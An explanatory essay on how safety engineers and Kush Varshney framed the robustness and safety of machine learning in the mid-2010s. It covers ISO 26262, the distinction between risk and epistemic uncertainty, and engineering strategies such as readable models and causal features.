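# How safety engineers understood machine learning robustness in the mid-2010s

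## Safety engineering and neural networks before 2016

In machine learning, engineers fit a model to examples instead of writing out the rules that a program should follow. A model is robust if it keeps performing acceptably when its inputs or surroundings differ from those of the examples. Around 2016 robustness became an urgent safety question because car and technology companies had begun to use learned models to recognise pedestrians and even to steer, and engineers who build systems that can kill people had to decide what would make such a component safe. Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, proposed a definition of safety for machine learning. Automotive researchers tried to fit learned components into ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. In the same years, researchers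 who worried about accidents from increasingly capable AI drew up their own list of open problems. The engineers brought to this discussion ideas far older than machine learning, along with two decades of attempts to assess neural networks for critical uses.

### Hazard, risk and the need for reserves

Safety engineers start from harm, which in ISO 26262 means physical injury or damage to people's health. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a car that follows the vehicle ahead too closely. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. In probabilistic risk analysis, the numerical form of the idea, engineers multiply the probability p of each bad outcome by its cost c and add up the products:

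risk = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006), a philosopher of technology in Stockholm, argued against defining a design's safety by how small its expected harm is, because engineers work almost entirely under uncertainty. Decision theorists speak of risk only where the probabilities are known, as at a roulette table, and of uncertainty where they are unknown or known too imprecisely. Uncertainty also covers outcomes that nobody has thought of. A component may have a well-documented failure rate, but the rate comes from past uses and may not hold in a new one. Nobody can put a meaningful number on how people will respond to a new design. Some drivers, for example, have driven faster or braked later when given better brakes.

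Engineers deal with this by keeping reserves. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 is calculated to bear twice the greatest load it is expected to meet. According to Hansson, such a factor guards against loads higher than foreseen, materials worse than foreseen, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Engineers could in principle express variation in loads and materials as probabilities, but measurements of a material's strength seldom suffice to tell one plausible probability curve from another. The candidate curves nearly agree in the middle but can differ enormously in the tails, where the failures are. Errors of theory are even harder to account for, because it is difficult to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is wrong.

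The case for independent barriers rests on the same reasoning. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The risk analysis puts the probability of sinking extremely low, and lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved. Hansson thinks the naval engineer should still include them, because the calculation may be wrong and the outcome would then be disastrous. However, this argument sets no limit on precautions, since the same doubt would support a second or third set of lifeboats. In practice, engineers have chosen the size of their reserves largely by experience and convention, and written the results into norms and standards.

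Hansson concedes that reducing uncertainty, strictly speaking, increases knowledge and not safety. It has a practical benefit when a designer must choose between two designs, because the possible dangers of the better-understood one fall within narrower bounds.

### How ISO 26262 organises safety

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, is the automotive version of a general industrial standard, IEC 61508. Engineers begin with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. For a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front, for example, they ask what could happen if the distance sensor failed. They rate each hazardous situation by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in such a situation, and how well the driver could still control the car. Together, the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. A hazard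 that needs no special safety management gets the label QM, for quality management.

For each hazard, the engineers then write a safety goal, for instance that the car must always keep a safe distance. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes how they refine this goal into functional requirements, then technical requirements, and finally hardware and software requirements. Each requirement inherits the ASIL of its safety goal.

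The ASIL determines how rigorous development must be. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), an earlier paper from the same University of Waterloo laboratory, gives error handling as an example. The standard recommends graceful degradation, in which a faulty system falls back to a reduced service, at levels A and B and highly recommends it at C and D. It makes no recommendation at A or B for independent parallel redundancy, in which separate units do the same job side by side, but recommends it at C and highly recommends it at D.

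Engineers picture software development under the standard as a letter V. The specifications run down the left arm, from the safety requirements through the architecture to the design of single units of code, and developers check that each specification is faithful to the one above it. The tests run up the right arm, where unit tests check the unit design, integration tests check the architecture, and final tests of the assembled software check the safety requirements. The developers collect the results in a safety case, a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe, which lets an assessor trace any piece of software back to the hazards it is supposed to control.

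This procedure relies on the principle, as Salay and Czarnecki put it, that enough rigour in development will reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, rather than on measuring how often the finished software fails. Machine-learning practice instead centres on a measured error rate and has few rules about how the developer achieves it, which is one reason learned components fit ISO 26262 badly. The standard also covers only hazards caused by malfunctions. If a camera and its software work exactly as built but overlook a pedestrian, nothing has malfunctioned. A separate standard for that kind of hazard was still under development in 2018.

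### Training, testing and rare cases

A neural network is a large collection of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs x by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve. With one common choice of curve, the hyperbolic tangent, the output of a unit is

y = tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

and the outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next.

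Engineers set a network's weights by training it on a set of examples labelled with the right answers, called the training set. They choose a loss function, which gives a number near zero for a good answer and a larger one for a worse answer. An algorithm then adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the average loss over all the examples. Because a network with enough weights can nearly memorise its examples, engineers hold back a test set that plays no part in training and use the error on it to estimate how the network will do on new inputs.

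That estimate is an average, so rare dangerous situations have little effect on it. Suppose a test set holds 10,000 street scenes, of which 20 show a person lying in the road. A network that misses all 20 and gets everything else right scores 99.8 percent. Even a network that handled all 20 correctly could have a true failure rate of nearly 14 percent on such scenes, at the 95 percent confidence level. Training has the same bias, because the algorithm reduces an average error that comes mostly from common scenes.

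Salay and colleagues point out that a training set can represent the world faithfully and still contain few critical cases, because such cases are rare. They also caution that the error rate comes with only a statistical guarantee, and that it describes performance over an unlimited number of inputs, whereas any actual car encounters a finite number and may do worse. As with the tails of a distribution in structural engineering, there is plenty of data about ordinary conditions and little about the ones that cause accidents.

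### Neural networks in critical systems, 1995 to 2010

Engineers were already building neural networks into machinery in the 1990s. *Application of Neural Networks in High Assurance Systems*, a survey by Schumann, Gupta and Liu (2010), covers their use in flight control, chemical engineering, power plants, automotive control and medicine. In safety-critical settings, though, the networks mostly gave advice, and a person or another system made the final decision. In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, Kurd and Kelly (2003), two computer scientists at the University of York, explained that this was because nobody had yet produced a convincing argument that the networks were safe.

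Researchers at York had worked on the problem for some years. In *Safety critical neural networks* (1995), Morgan and Austin complained that there was no "rigid" method of specifying a neural network, meaning a method that leaves no room for misinterpretation. In 1996 they and D. F. Bedford published a list of requirements that any standard for certifying such networks should meet. The list, which has eighteen entries, appears in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2019), where a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional body, compared it with its own objectives. A standard should specify how developers obtain the network's high-level goals, how they make sure that the training data represent those goals, and how they identify the ways the network can fail and the consequences of each failure. Testers should check that the network has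 learned the principles implicit in its training data, and should investigate its behaviour over the whole input space.

The 2019 working group found that its objectives covered every relevant entry in the 1996 list. However, nothing in the list corresponded to the group's objectives on adaptation, which include updates after deployment and differences between the training data and the data encountered in operation. The group attributed this gap to the list's age.

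In the United States, the pressure came from aviation. NASA wanted flight-control software that could compensate for a stuck rudder or a missing control surface. Its slides on the project gave the aim as landing a damaged airplane or at least getting it back to a safe ejection site (NASA, 2009). Researchers at the agency's Dryden centre flew the software on a heavily modified F-15B, SpaceNews reported. The software used two kinds of neural network. One had its weights fixed before flight and supplied the coefficients that describe how stable the aircraft is, while the other kept adapting in the air.

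Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002), in *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, explain how to check the fixed network. They advise engineers to train it on increasingly complex data until it reaches the smallest error with the fewest weights, then freeze the weights and run it on separate test data. Engineers should record the minimum, maximum and average error, look for unexpected jumps in the output between the wind-tunnel measurements, and compare every coefficient with its valid range. These checks go well beyond an average score, and they were feasible because the engineers knew from aerodynamics which outputs were plausible. For the network that kept learning in flight, the paper offers much less guidance and refers to research under way.

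Work of this kind grew into a handbook, *Guidance for the Verification and Validation of Neural Networks* (Pullum, Taylor and Darrah, 2007), which draws on more than five years of research that began with NASA's needs. It supplements IEEE Standard 1012, a general standard for checking software, and follows that standard's processes from acquisition to maintenance. It also covers matters that ordinary software does not raise, such as analyzing training sets and monitoring a network in operation. Four years earlier, *Verification and validation of neural networks* (Taylor, Darrah and Moats, 2003) had reported that neural networks did not fit the existing ways of developing and certifying software, and that testing on data similar to the training data was one of the few checks available.

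Kurd and Kelly thought that better testing would not be enough. Developers who trained several different networks for the same task and combined their answers did get lower error on a test set, but they still could not say what function any of the networks computed, and so could not show that they had found and controlled the hazards. The two authors proposed four criteria on which a safety case could rest:

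- the network's mapping from inputs to outputs matches the intended function, or a part of it whose hazards the engineers have dealt with;
- its behaviour stays predictable and repeatable while it learns, so that new training does not spoil answers that were right before;
- it tolerates faulty inputs, including inputs outside the specified range;
- it does not produce hazardous outputs, whatever the input.

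They developed the scheme further with Austin in Kurd, Kelly and Austin (2007), *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems*. They criticised the 1996 requirements, which Austin had co-written, for relying on evidence that developers had followed a process and including too little on how the network's behaviour became safer. The criticism is fair for the entries about staff knowledge and committees, but less so for those about failure modes and the input space. They proposed a network built around readable rules. Experts write down what they know as if-then rules, an algorithm converts the rules into an initial network, training refines it, and the engineers extract the revised rules and inspect them. Kurd and Kelly (2005), in *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, applied a network of this type to jet engines. They acknowledge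 that constraints tight enough to support a safety argument can also limit performance.

### Deep networks for driving

These methods suited small networks with a few meaningful inputs. If a network has four inputs and each is tried at ten values, a computer can test all 10,000 combinations in moments. A colour image of 200 by 100 pixels has 60,000 input values, so tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible images. Rule extraction has a similar problem, because no expert can write down what a pedestrian looks like in terms of pixels.

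Deep networks, which stack many layers of units, became the leading method of image recognition after 2012, and driving requires image recognition. Developers also wanted the networks to do more than advise. In 2016 Mariusz Bojarski and colleagues at Nvidia trained a deep network to produce steering commands directly from raw sensor data. Self-driving cars usually have separate components for jobs such as lane detection and path planning, and a safety engineer can write requirements for each one. Salay and colleagues observe that the Nvidia approach did not use these separate components.

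## Varshney's definition of safety for machine learning

In January 2016 Kush Varshney released a short paper, *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, that applied this older thinking about risk and uncertainty to machine learning. In it he thanks a fellow researcher, Cynthia Rudin, for asking him what he meant by "safety". Engineers mostly defined safety separately for each field. In examples Varshney gave later, a safe toy has no lead paint and a safe road does not curve too sharply. Neither rule helps anyone judge a model that predicts whether a patient is ill, so Varshney (2016) looked for a definition general enough to apply to machine learning, which had no safety rules of its own.

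### The definition and its origin

Society can attach a cost to each outcome a system produces, though sometimes with difficulty. An unwanted outcome is a harm only if its cost exceeds some threshold, so a bad film recommendation is not a safety matter. Like decision theorists, Varshney separates risk, which is the expected cost of harm, from uncertainty. He calls uncertainty epistemic when people lack knowledge that they could obtain in principle, even if gathering it would be impractical. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise, and more data does not remove it. Varshney defines safety as "the reduction or minimization of risk and uncertainty of harmful events", so engineers should reduce both the probability of the harms they expect and the possibility of harms they do not expect.

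Suppose a hospital uses a model to find tumours in X-ray images. If long experience shows that the model misses 1 percent of tumours, the hospital faces a risk it can calculate. If the hospital buys a new scanner whose images differ from those in the training set, nobody knows how many tumours the model will miss, so the hospital also faces epistemic uncertainty.

Varshney took the definition from a 2012 handbook chapter by the philosopher Niklas Möller. In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) had collected 24 principles from the safety engineering literature, sorted them into four categories, and concluded that distinguishing risk from uncertainty makes important aspects of them easier to understand. Varshney's definition drops Hansson's reservation that reducing uncertainty increases knowledge but not safety, which has an odd result. If the hospital tests its model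 on the new scanner and finds that it misses 10 percent of tumours, the test has reduced the uncertainty and raised the estimated risk, but the patients are exactly as safe as before and become safer only when the hospital acts on the result.

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, October 2016) extended the analysis to physical systems. Homa Alemzadeh had written her doctoral thesis on the resilience of medical devices, and the new examples included surgical robots and self-driving cars. The 2017 revision added the practical consequence that developers must minimise both risk and uncertainty where errors can be harmful, but need only minimise risk where they cannot.

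### Where empirical risk minimization falls short

Statistical learning theory already has a quantity called risk. Let X stand for the inputs to a model, Y for the right answers, h for the model, and L for the loss function. Let f(x, y) describe how often each combination of input and answer occurs in the world. The true risk of the model is its expected loss:

R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)] = ∫∫ L(h(x), y) f(x, y) dy dx

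If the model predicts a number, L might be the squared error (h(x) − y)². The integral adds up the loss on every possible case, weighted by how often the case occurs. Since nobody knows f, developers collect m examples, which they assume to be independent draws from f, and minimise the average loss on those:

Rₘ(h) = (1/m) [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

This average is the empirical risk, and training a model to make it small is empirical risk minimization. As m grows, the empirical risk approaches the true risk for all the candidate models at once, a result that rests on work by Glivenko and Cantelli. When there are few examples and the models are very flexible, the model with the smallest empirical risk may still have a large true risk. Developers guard against this by restricting or penalising complexity, which Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of the theory, called structural risk minimization.

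All of this assumes that the examples come from f. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a project to predict which IBM employees would resign within six months. Some employees had joined through acquisitions, under contracts that committed them to stay for a fixed time. The contract terms helped predict resignations in the historical data, but the pattern would not continue. Some labels were also wrong, because the researchers had counted everyone still at IBM as staying, including people about to leave. Statisticians have methods for training data that differ from the cases in use. Under covariate shift, one kind of difference, they can give extra weight to the training examples that most resemble those cases. Such methods require some knowledge of how the two sets of data differ, and Varshney worries about situations in which nobody can get that knowledge.

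The examples may also come from the right distribution and still leave large regions empty. IBM's data could contain only one employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion. A model's prediction for such a person depends almost entirely on its inductive bias, meaning the assumptions built into the kind of model that the developers chose. Suppose that developers fit a model of braking distance to cars travelling at 40 to 60 kilometres per hour. At a steady deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the true distance rises with the square of the speed. A straight line through the two ends of the data is never more than about half a metre off within that range, so tests there would give the developers little reason to prefer a curve. At 120 kilometres per hour, the line predicts 53 metres, but the true distance is 79 metres.

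Varshney next points out that a system may meet few cases in use. Suppose a diagnostic model has a true error rate of 1 percent and a clinic uses it on 20 patients. The chance that it gets them all right is 0.99²⁰, or 81.8 percent, which leaves an 18.2 percent chance of at least one error. A single error would make the observed rate 5 percent, five times the true rate. If 1,000 clinics each did the same, about 182 would see a rate of 5 percent or worse. A web company that made a million predictions with the same true error rate would almost certainly observe a rate between 0.97 and 1.03 percent.

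Varshney counts this among the epistemic uncertainties, but it fits his definition of risk better. The calculation uses a known error rate, and learning more about the model would not change the result. The expected value is a problem for the clinic because it hides the spread around it. The clinic would face epistemic uncertainty if it did not know whether the 1 percent applied to its own patients, who might be older or sicker than those in the test set. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2021) observe in their survey, *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning*, that a patient wants to know how reliable the test is in her own case, which an average does not show.

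Finally, the loss function measures prediction error but not how much the error harms people. In the usual formulation, a spam filter makes the same error when it hides an urgent message sent by someone's boss as when it hides an advertisement. To reflect the harm, the loss would have to depend on the input x as well as on the answer. It would also depend on whose interests count. A loan applicant wants approval regardless of ability to repay, a lender wants to approve only those who will probably repay, and society also wants the decisions to be fair. Varshney and Alemzadeh report on a model for approving loans for solar panels in rural India. Using applicants' surnames improved its accuracy by a couple of percentage points, but surnames there strongly indicate religion and caste, and the decisions became less fair, which made the model worse by society's measure.

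Physical systems have too many possible outcomes to list, let alone to assess the harm of each. Alemzadeh and other researchers had tried to learn the harms from records, by searching 14 years of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration about accidents and malfunctions in robotic surgery. The agency had more than 10,000 such events on file for 2011 to 2013 alone. This approach helps with the kinds of accident that have already happened.

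The point about loss functions weakens Varshney's claim that risk minimization captures the risk component of safety but misses the uncertainty. Risk minimization captures the risk only if the loss measures harm, and he shows that it usually does not. A developer who minimises the average number of wrong answers has therefore not yet minimised risk as Varshney defines it.

### Type A and Type B applications

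Varshney observed that applications of machine learning fall into two groups, which he called Type A and Type B, names he had used in a paper of 2015. In January 2016 his examples of Type A were medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing. His examples of Type B were a streaming service choosing how much to compress a video, a web portal choosing its top news story, and a transcription system classifying speech sounds. Varshney and Alemzadeh later characterised the two groups this way:

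| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences of errors | Harmful, such as death or injury | Less costly, such as a loss of money or information |
| Epistemic uncertainty | Many sources | Little, owing to very large training and test sets and the freedom to experiment |
| Time of impact | Immediate or near-term | Long-term and hypothetical |
| Examples | Medical robots, autonomous cars, power grids, loan approval, sentencing and parole | Web advertising, media recommendation, spam filtering |

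Varshney saw no inherent reason for high-stakes applications to also be the more uncertain ones, but in his examples they were. A news portal, unlike a hospital, can train on billions of clicks and test changes on live users. He concluded that developers of Type B applications can concentrate on minimising risk, while those of Type A applications need additional strategies, which he borrowed from other branches of engineering.

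He offers no data for this pattern beyond the examples, and there are exceptions. A large bank may have records of millions of past loans, yet its refusals still matter a great deal to the people refused. A streaming service that opens in a new country has little data on its viewers there and can harm almost none of them. Self-driving cars, which belong to Type A, do not lack data in the ordinary sense. Varshney and Alemzadeh cite the first known death in a car on autopilot, in 2016, which came after more than 130 million miles of driving with the system. The car failed to brake for a truck that was unusually high and white against a bright sky. Those miles had reduced uncertainty about common situations but had done little to reduce it for rare ones.

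The 2017 revision drops the two labels. In it, Varshney and Alemzadeh discuss cyber-physical systems, decision sciences and data products, and claim only that applications with higher costs tend to have higher uncertainty.

General-purpose language models have since made it much harder to sort applications into these two types. The same model can suggest a film to one user and answer another's question about the dose of a medicine. Its developers have enormous amounts of training data, as in Type B, but some of its answers can injure people, as in Type A. Varshney's definition of safety is easier to apply to such a model than the two types are, because it allows the harm from an error to be severe for some inputs and trivial for others. Applying it would require finding the inputs where errors could be harmful and reducing both risk and uncertainty there. But users choose the inputs, and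 the developers do not know beforehand which ones will matter.

### Whether epistemic uncertainty is separate from risk

Varshney's definition depends on a distinction between risk and uncertainty that, he acknowledges, some decision theorists would reject. They hold that a rational person can express any uncertainty as a probability, in which case there is only risk, and asking engineers to minimise uncertainty as well adds nothing. In a talk at the Carnegie Council, an ethics organisation in New York, *When it comes to machine learning, are safety and ethics the same thing?*, Varshney said that a "Bayesian sort of person" might argue this way, and asked his audience to treat the two as different for the talk. He does not defend the distinction in the 2016 paper either, except to say that he follows Möller.

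Hüllermeier and Waegeman, who cite Varshney's paper as a reason to take uncertainty seriously, provide much of the missing argument. They compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure of both and, as Bayesians argue, should treat them alike if forced to bet at once. But a dictionary will settle the meaning of the word, while nothing will settle the coin toss beforehand. The difference matters to anyone who can refuse to answer, postpone the decision or look for more information.

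The same holds for models. Two diagnostic models might both have an estimated error rate of 1 percent, one based on 1,000 errors in 100,000 tests and the other on 1 error in 100 tests. The first model's true rate almost certainly lies between 0.94 and 1.06 percent, while the second's could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.4 percent. A hospital that had to choose today, using 1 percent as its best estimate for both, would calculate the same expected harm for each. A hospital that could wait a month would do well to test the second model further, since it might be much better or much worse. A car that must brake now cannot postpone its decision, but its manufacturer could have postponed selling it to do more testing.

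A Bayesian can reply that the spread in the second model's error rate is itself a probability distribution, so probability theory handles this case. This is correct and limits what the example proves. The reply is less convincing for the outcomes Hansson had in mind, which nobody has thought of, because assigning probabilities requires a list of possibilities. The Bayesian can set aside some probability for "anything else", but no data indicate how much. *A Framework for Ensuring Robust and Reliable AI Systems*, a 2024 position paper on AI with quantitative safety guarantees, calls for a mathematical model of the world that can handle both Bayesian and "Knightian" uncertainty. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty without known probabilities. Some AI safety researchers thus still find it useful to distinguish the two.

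### The missing measure

Developers can use a formula to compare the risk of two models. Varshney's 2016 paper lists sources of epistemic uncertainty but gives no way to measure it and no rule for trading it against risk when the two conflict. Varshney recommends models that people can read and check. He admits that they may be less accurate on data like the training data, but says they are safer because they reduce epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a readable model misses 2 percent of tumours and an unreadable one misses 1 percent on the same test set. Whether the readable model is safer depends on how badly the other might fail on patients unlike those in the test set, and the definition alone cannot settle that. Hansson's argument for lifeboats had the same gap. Taken literally, a rule to minimise both risk and epistemic uncertainty would favour never using the model at all.

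Epistemic uncertainty also depends on how engineers describe the problem. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example with two classes of objects that overlap when a model sees only one feature of each. No amount of data will separate the classes, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the developers add a second feature, the classes become separable, but the model is harder to fit and needs more data, so epistemic uncertainty replaces the aleatoric uncertainty. Similarly, an engineer who removed a car's radar and kept only its camera could lower the epistemic uncertainty while making the car worse at detecting objects in the dark. The loss would still count under Varshney's definition, because the risk would go up. But an engineer cannot judge a design by its epistemic uncertainty alone, or directly compare figures from two systems with different sensors.

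### Harms outside the definition

To decide whether an outcome counts as harm, Varshney and Alemzadeh ask whether its "immediate human costs" are severe enough. An algorithm that shows a person an advertisement for a lower-paying job in place of a better one might lead to a worse life years later, but they do not regard "such a delayed and only hypothetical consequence as a safety issue". They treat a spam filter that blocks an important email the same way.

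It is practical to draw a line somewhere, because if every possible disadvantage counted, nearly all software would need the precautions meant for surgical robots, and those precautions can reduce accuracy. But this line is hard to apply consistently. In the October 2016 report, the model that predicts resignations is a Type A application. IBM wanted it so that the company could offer raises to people who might leave. An employee whom it overlooked would miss a raise, which is much like missing an advertisement for a better job. A refused loan is also Type A, though it does much of its damage slowly.

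The line also leaves out small chances of harm spread over many people. If 50 million people see a biased advertisement and 1 in 100,000 of them ends up in a worse job because of it, 500 people have lost out. The formula for risk would include them if each loss were serious enough to count as a harm, but the requirement that the cost be immediate excludes them before anyone calculates the risk. The total would be real even though each case is hypothetical in the sense that nobody could identify the 500 people.

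Others define safety differently. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine the view that AI safety research is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems, which would include work on biased job advertisements. They find this view simple and appealing, but think it conflicts with how many AI safety researchers and organisations talk. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". This definition requires people to judge whether a risk is acceptable, whereas Varshney's first requires them to judge whether an outcome is bad enough to be a harm. Neither judgement is purely technical. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that the public tolerates hundreds of thousands of deaths a year in motor vehicles but only tens in commercial aircraft.

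Varshney named two further limits of his analysis in January 2016. He had considered only harm from predictions, although a machine-learning system can also harm people by disclosing private data. He also had not separated nominal safety, meaning that a design meets the regulations, from substantive safety, which is how the system actually performs over the years.

### Varshney's later versions

Varshney kept the definition and gradually made it part of a broader idea, trustworthiness. In the Carnegie Council talk he put more weight on the loss function than he had in 2016. He said a practitioner's task is to encode society's values in that function, and he called this value alignment problem the crux for systems such as self-driving cars, which have so many possible states. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Varshney (2019) wrote about public demand for fairness,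 interpretability, robustness and a record of where models and data come from. In *On Mismatched Detection and Safe, Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Varshney (2020) divided trust into basic accuracy, reliability, human interaction and aligned purpose, and tied the first two to safety.

Varshney put these ideas into a book. Manning offered an early edition as *Trust in Machine Learning*, and Varshney published the finished work himself in 2022 as *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. In the early edition, the chapter *Safety* follows a data scientist at a fictional lending company who has to specify what a safe system would be. Varshney describes safety there as minimising two types of uncertainty, aleatoric and epistemic, and links risk with the aleatoric type. He treats aleatoric uncertainty using probability and epistemic uncertainty using possibility, which formalises his 2016 remark about the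 possibility of unexpected harms.

In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Safety and Teaming*, the slides for a May 2022 talk, Varshney (2022) repeated the definition almost word for word, including the remark that some decision theorists disagree. He also presented new work with IBM colleagues on judging safety by a model's largest deviation over a chosen set of inputs. For decision trees and some other readable models, a computer can calculate this deviation exactly and quickly. Unlike empirical risk, which is an average, it is a worst case, so a single dangerous input is enough to raise it. Engineers still have to choose the set of inputs, and the result does not cover situations they leave out.

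## Four engineering strategies applied to machine learning

A definition of safety gives developers an aim but no methods. For methods, Varshney went back to Möller and Hansson, whose four categories of safety principles are inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Varshney and Alemzadeh found a counterpart in machine learning for each:

| Strategy | Engineering examples | Counterpart in machine learning |
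|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design: leave the hazard out | An airship without hydrogen | Models that people can read; only features that cause the outcome |
| Safety reserves: allow for worse than expected | A bridge stronger than its expected load | Training for the worst of several possible conditions |
| Safe fail: stay safe when something goes wrong | Electrical fuses, safety valves on boilers | A model that can decline to answer |
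| Procedural safeguards: measures outside the core design | Audits, training, posted warnings | Software that guides its users; open code and data |

Engineers prefer some of these strategies to others. Hansson calls inherently safe design a recommended first step. Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, illustrates a similar scheme from the chemical industry with a lawn mower. A string trimmer has no blade to cut anyone. The deck of an ordinary mower keeps hands and feet away from the blade without sensing or moving anything. A dead man's switch stops the blade when the operator lets go of the handle, and a trained operator wears steel-toed shoes. Hendershot ranks these measures from usually most to least reliable, with those that depend on people last, though real systems need most of them.

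### Readable models

Varshney worried that deep networks and other complex models reach high accuracy partly by exploiting quirks of the training data, and that nobody can tell how they will behave when those quirks disappear. People who can read a model can find such quirks and remove them. Minimising risk does not by itself produce a readable model, so developers have to restrict the set of models they consider to readable ones.

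The IBM team predicting resignations insisted on a readable model. They used C5.0, a program that builds decision trees and can present them as if-then rules. When they read the rules, they discovered the temporary pattern in the contracts of staff from an acquired company. An unreadable model could have relied on the same pattern unnoticed and still scored well on historical data.

The comparison with the airship is loose, however. Without hydrogen, the airship's gas cannot burn, whoever is in charge. A list of rules removes the hazard only if somebody reads it and knows enough about acquisitions to see that the rule will expire. Readability therefore depends on people, as do the procedural measures at the bottom of Hendershot's order. Removing the contract terms is closer to removing the hydrogen, although it deals with only that hazard.

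Varshney accepted some loss of accuracy in readable models. Recent comparisons suggest that this loss is often small when the data form a table, with a row for each case and a column for each feature. Several of them include the explainable boosting machine, which mostly adds up a separate curve for each feature, so a person can see on a graph how much age, for instance, contributes to a prediction. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), this model scored 0.8430, compared with 0.8439 for CatBoost, a leading method that combines many decision trees. It took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while a large pretrained model for tables took 19 minutes.

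Other studies report the AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), the explainable boosting machine had a mean AUC of 0.9188 across 40 datasets, slightly above two leading tree-based methods at 0.9174 and 0.9168. Two more compact readable models scored 0.6 to 1.4 points below all three. A model can thus be readable, in that each part is visible, yet much longer than a page of rules. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that compact models also took longer to train and that no method was consistently best at classification.

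Sometimes a readable model loses more accuracy. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an unreadable model reached an AUC of 0.917 and a readable one 0.900. The unreadable model would correctly order about 17 more of every 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case. The study recommends keeping the accurate model and explaining it afterwards, because predictions rebuilt from the explanations alone were nearly as good. Varshney and Alemzadeh had not accepted this approach as a form of inherently safe design, since the explanation is not the rule that the model uses. Explaining a model afterwards also carries a risk of error that a model that is its own explanation avoids. The researchers found that the obvious way of reading the output of LIME, a popular explanation tool, reversed every explanation, and they wrote a test to guard against this mistake.

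These results come from tables, where each column means something to a person. Deep networks generally perform best where data are plentiful, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), although they usually do worse than tree-based methods on tables. Camera images have no such columns, and in 2017 Varshney and Alemzadeh knew of no self-driving car with an inherently safe design of this kind.

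### Causal features

Varshney's other form of inherently safe design was to leave out features that do not cause the outcome. A feature that is only correlated with the outcome in the training data may not be correlated with it elsewhere, but a cause should still have its effect. IBM had another reason to care about causes, because the raises it planned would help only if pay was one of the reasons people were leaving.

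Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the idea on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task they chose the features that almost certainly influence the outcome. For diabetes these were education, former smoking, sex and marital status, 4 of the 25 available features. They trained models on one part of the population and tested them on another. In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were more accurate than models that used only causes, on both the original and the new population. Their accuracy also dropped no more between the two populations. Adding effects of the outcome, such as the high blood pressure that diabetes can cause, improved the causal models' accuracy on new populations.

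*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) gives a constructed example with three models. The first relies on a shortcut and has error rates of 1 and 4 percent in the two places where it was trained, but 49 percent in a new place. The second uses only the causes of the outcome and has a 20 percent error rate everywhere. The third uses an effect of the outcome whose relationship to it happens to be stable, and it makes few errors anywhere. Prediction depends on stable relationships, which effects can have as well as causes. A doctor trying to detect skin cancer, for example, would use its symptoms even though they do not cause it.

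Causal features do better when the shift is large enough. Nastl and Hardt found this in simulations, and Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) proved a version of it for linear models in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* They assume that developers have several candidate models, each built on features that might be stable, and a few labelled cases from the new setting. Large shifts widen the gap between the candidates' errors in that setting, so fewer cases are needed to identify the best one. Halving the gap roughly doubles the number of cases needed. When the gap is too small for the number of cases available, no method can reliably use the causal knowledge.

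*CAFE* (2026) presents a method that uses approximate causal knowledge to construct features, and reports that its performance fell three to four times less under shift than the strongest competing methods' did. The researchers designed those shifts to leave the causal mechanism intact, which favours a causal method. In a more informative test on real data, the model kept between 91.4 and 95.2 percent of its performance when it was moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018.

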